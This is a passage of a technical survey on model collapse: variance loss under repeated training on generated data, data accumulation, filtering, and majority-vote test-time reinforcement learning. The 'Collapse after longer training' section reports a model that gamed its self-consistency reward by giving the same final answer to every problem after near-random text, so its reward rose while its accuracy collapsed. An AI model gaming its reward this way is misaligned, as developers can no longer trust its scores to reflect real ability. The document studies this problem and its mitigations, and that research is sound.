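Rare outputs can disappear in a single round. An output with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples, and if it is absent, a model that copies the observed frequencies will never produce it again. In other runs the output becomes more common by luck, so its average share across runs stays at 1%. But the probability that two randomly chosen outputs differ falls by an average of 1% per round, as does the variance. A neural network would usually leave the lost output some small probability, and might regain it by generalising from similar examples.

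These losses come from sampling noise alone, so larger samples slow them down. Biased sampling is worse because drawing more examples doesn't reduce the loss. For example, generating the data at a temperature of 0.9 multiplies the variance of a Gaussian by 0.9 every round, so only 35% of the variance remains after ten rounds.

### Keeping the original data

Shumailov and colleagues first reported model collapse in a 2023 preprint, and *Nature* published a version in July 2024. The preprint led to fears that generated text on the web would ruin future models. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in reply, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), that the outcome depends on whether generated data replace the original data or accumulate alongside them. They analysed linear regression with $d$ coefficients, $T$ examples per round and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The test error soon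 levelled off when the data accumulated, but when each round's data replaced the last, it kept growing with each round, at a rate set by $\sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$.

The Gaussian example shows why. Suppose the developer keeps every earlier example and adds 100 generated ones per round. The fit in round $k$ then uses $100k$ examples, so the newest 100 change it only slightly. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/(k^2 n)$, with $n = 100$, so the first three rounds lose about 1%, 0.25% and 0.11%. These losses have a finite sum, so 98.4% of the variance is expected to remain however long the process continues, even though only 1% of the examples are real by round 100.

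A fixed share of real data works too. If 10 of the 100 examples in every round are new real ones and the other 90 come from the latest model, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the original.

Current pretraining is closer to accumulation than to replacement, because developers can keep older text while generated text spreads on the web. Post-training sometimes uses only generated examples, as in Olmo 3 Think, whose SFT answers all came from two other models. That model lost 62% of its diversity at SFT. With 2.3 million examples, the Gaussian formula predicts that sampling noise would cause a loss of less than one part in a million, so a narrow or unrepresentative source is a much more likely cause. Collecting more examples from the same source would not fix that.

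Training on generated data can have effects other than narrowing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found studies in which models drifted towards uniform outputs or amplified the flaws of earlier models.

### Filtering generated data

Developers can remove bad outputs before the next round of training. Aithal and colleagues tested this by repeatedly training diffusion models on handwritten digits and two-dimensional Gaussian data that the models had generated. They used their detector to remove samples that fell between modes, which helped stabilise the training. The detector relies on the model's denoising history, so it needed no outside information about which samples were valid.

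A filter that checks answers against the truth can improve accuracy, but it cannot restore valid outputs that the model has stopped producing. If a model's correct solutions use method A nine times as often as method B, a perfect filter removes every error but keeps the 9 to 1 ratio. If the developer then retrains the model on 100 filtered solutions per round, the chance that two solutions use different methods still falls by an average of 1% per round.

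Small biases in the filter compound much faster. If the filter accepts every ordinary solution but only 80% of equally correct unusual ones, the share of unusual solutions falls from 10% to 1.2% in ten rounds.

Real data and checkers therefore fix different problems. Real data can supply valid outputs that the model never generates, which a checker can't do because it only evaluates the model's own outputs. Likewise, the theorem showing that negative examples make validity and breadth compatible also requires valid examples that eventually cover the whole language.

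### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Reinforcement learning usually requires known answers or a program that can check the model's answers. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead uses the model's most common answer to a question as the label. The model answers each question many times, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

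This can entrench an error. In the earlier sharpening example, the leading wrong answer has a probability of 40%, the right answer 30% and three other wrong answers 10% each. In a batch of 64 responses, the leading wrong answer wins the vote about four times in five. When it does, training rewards every response that ends in it and gives no reward to responses that end in the right answer. The wrong answer then becomes more common, which makes it more likely to win the next vote.

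He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived the size of the effect from the usual KL-penalised objective. If $p$ is the current share of the majority answer and training ran to the optimum before the next vote, the new share would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

so the odds of the majority answer would rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Real training takes a much smaller step between votes. Even if each step raised the odds by only 10%, the wrong answer would go from 40% to 98.7% in 50 steps, assuming it won every vote, and the right answer would fall to 0.6%. With a checker that rewarded the right answer instead, the same 50 steps would raise it from 30% to 98.1%.

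In the limit, the model gives only responses that end in the majority answer, in the same relative proportions as before training. Right-or-wrong rewards filter the model's responses in the same way, but keep those that end in the correct answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) likewise proves that a majority reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct.

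Rewarding certainty directly has a similar effect. If the reward is an answer's log-probability under the reference model, the KL-penalised target raises every probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, this squares the probabilities, and the leading wrong answer in the example rises from 40% to 57%.

### When the first majority loses

The proof by He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer never changes, which is reasonable for very large samples. With small samples, chance can decide between two close answers. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated how often the runner-up wins. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable score,

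$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx P\Big(Z > \frac{\zeta_0}{\bar{\sigma}\sqrt{\eta}}\Big)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap between the two scores, $\eta$ is the effective step size and $\bar{\sigma}$ measures the noise in the votes. A smaller gap or a larger step gives the runner-up a better chance. In one simulated question with eight samples per vote, it won 30% of the time. The lead usually stopped changing hands long before the winner approached certainty.

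A network's answers all depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers the probability of minor answers can also lower that of a leading one. Hwang and colleagues measured this coupling in three small models before training them on multiple-choice questions. They predicted which answer would win more accurately than a statistical model fitted to the results afterwards. Training on many questions at once increased the effect. The initial leader won 68% of the time in sets of 64 questions, compared with 83% when each question had its own training run.

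On the 1,792 questions where one answer reached 95% and training continued, no other answer overtook it. Self-training can therefore correct an initial error by luck, but mostly early in training and mostly when the right answer is a close second. The experiments covered only single-letter answers, so they may not describe long reasoning well.

### Early gains without labels

Majority-vote training has often improved accuracy substantially. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) result in which a model's majority-answer accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. Training that only reinforced each question's existing majority answer could not have raised this accuracy.

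Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that training on some questions improves the model's answers to others. Developers update a model on many questions at once, and the researchers found that a question's own label caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels matter only if they push the model in a common direction. In five models, errors in the majority vote pushed in nearly unrelated directions and mostly cancelled, while correct labels reinforced each other. In one early batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the researchers estimated that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

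They also deliberately corrupted true labels. Flipping about 30% at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share according to response length turned the update slightly *away* from the correct direction. The pattern of errors therefore mattered more than their number. Popular misconceptions may be the worst case, because the same mistake can affect many questions.

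This is good evidence about the start of training, but Wilson and colleagues trained for only about 20 steps. Even in that time, they found that small errors were accumulating slightly faster than independent errors would.

### Collapse after longer training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for longer. On two of their three training sets, training with majority-vote rewards matched the best results of training on true answers, and at its peak the model was about twice as accurate as before training. When the model trained on DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while its reward jumped. It had begun to answer almost every problem with nearly random text followed by the same final answer.

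Giving the same answer to every problem maximizes this reward, because the responses to each problem always agree. A model that does this shows both mode collapse and confident error. Training on true answers kept improving the model over the same period.

He and colleagues tried five rewards based on agreement or certainty, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. With the most stable settings, collapse came after about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways:

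- Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, since every extra token lowers the product.
- Rewarding low average entropy led to repetitive text, because repeated tokens are easy to predict.
- Majority voting and a measure of how far next-token probabilities are from uniform led to a slower decline.

Models trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse within 600 steps, but those trained on 512 or more did. He and colleagues suggest that a model can settle on an answer to each of a few problems without changing its general behaviour. A model trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong became certain of those wrong answers, yet still improved on other tests.

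This makes TTRL safer when developers train on a small test set, but average scores can still hide losses on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each problem in experiments with three models. Only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while the models got worse on 21.6%. The losses were concentrated in the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.8% for the strongest, Qwen3 4B.

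A model that gets worse on a problem has not always lost the ability to solve it. Llama's average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, which would be impossible if it could no longer solve 53.8% of the problems at all. On the same test, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the majority answer was still changing often, but only 3.3% after it had settled. The 41.1% figure shows that many correct answers were available early in training, before the majority vote shifted to wrong ones.

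Lin and colleagues used changes in the majority answer as a warning sign. Their method weakens the reward when the majority is unstable, gives some credit to common minority answers and often skips problems whose majority answer was contested but has since settled. Without using any true labels, it raised average accuracy over four tests by 2.1 to 5.1 points compared with ordinary TTRL.

Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse, with similar accuracy, by using labels from the original model instead of the model being trained. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as those from the current model but produced much less of the useful update. Fixed labels may therefore make training more stable but less efficient. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also delayed the collapse, as did stopping early, although choosing when to stop required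 a small set of known answers.

### Blocking updates to the final answer

The model that gave every problem the same answer could get more reward by changing a few answer tokens than by improving its reasoning. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, prevented this by masking the final answer, so that the reward could update the reasoning tokens but not the answer tokens. They also rewarded each answer in proportion to its share of the votes, and added votes by having the model compare pairs of its own solutions.

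With ordinary majority voting, accuracy collapsed as the number of different answers in each batch fell, until the model gave the same answer across whole batches. With masking, training stayed stable for ten passes through the data. Removing the mask while keeping the other changes brought the collapse back. Giving answer tokens a quarter of the normal update did not cause collapse, but half caused a gradual decline and three-quarters a rapid collapse. This is strong evidence that direct updates to the answer tokens caused this form of collapse, at least in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

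Ye and colleagues also trained models directly on five mathematics tests. The table averages their results, with "several" meaning that at least one of 4 to 16 attempts was correct:

| Model | Before: one attempt | Before: several | Majority vote: one attempt | Majority vote: several | Masked: one attempt | Masked: several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 27.3% | 49.6% | 38.0% | 47.3% | 41.5% | 52.3% |
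| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.6% | 46.3% | 33.2% | 37.0% | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7% | 56.8% | 46.9% | 52.2% | 46.8% | 55.2% |

Majority voting made every model more accurate on a single attempt but reduced its coverage, the share of problems it could solve in several attempts. Ye and colleagues report that Llama's average accuracy fell from 36.9% to 35.1%, but that average combines single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores. Llama's single-attempt accuracy rose while its answers became less varied. Masking restored most of the lost coverage for two models and raised Qwen3's above its original level, although the full method also changed the reward.

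### Comparison with an external checker

According to the decoupling argument, errors will persist when no signal depends on whether answers are right. The runs on DAPO support this, because majority-vote and true-answer training began with similar gains and only the majority-vote runs collapsed. True answers also helped before any collapse. Wilson and colleagues found that 20 steps of training raised the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with true answers.

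But a lack of outside feedback does not always lead to collapse. Models improved for hundreds of steps without it, and masking prevented collapse even though the rewards still came from the model's own votes. A model can also check its own answers when checking is easier than solving. He and colleagues had a model judge its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to over 80% accuracy. They class this as an external reward, although the verdicts came from the model itself. A base model of the same size succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

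Checking outputs against the right answers can improve accuracy without preserving variety. In the route-finding experiments by Wang, Shen and colleagues, a program checked every route, yet valid routes kept getting less varied after accuracy had reached 100%. Wilson and colleagues compared both kinds of reward after ten steps on the hardest MATH-500 problems. Rewards based on true answers led to higher majority-vote accuracy (59.0% against 54.1%), but coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, was about the same (85.5% against 86.2%). Results varied widely between repeated runs, so this is only weak evidence that the advantage of using true answers did not extend to coverage.

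He et al. found that entropy fell more slowly in training with true answers than with majority votes. Checking outputs against true answers may therefore slow the loss of variety, though entropy measures variety only indirectly.

The decoupling argument is consistent with these results, but it does not explain why variety falls instead of staying the same. Variety falls because of sampling noise and larger updates for common answers, which both occur with or without a checker.
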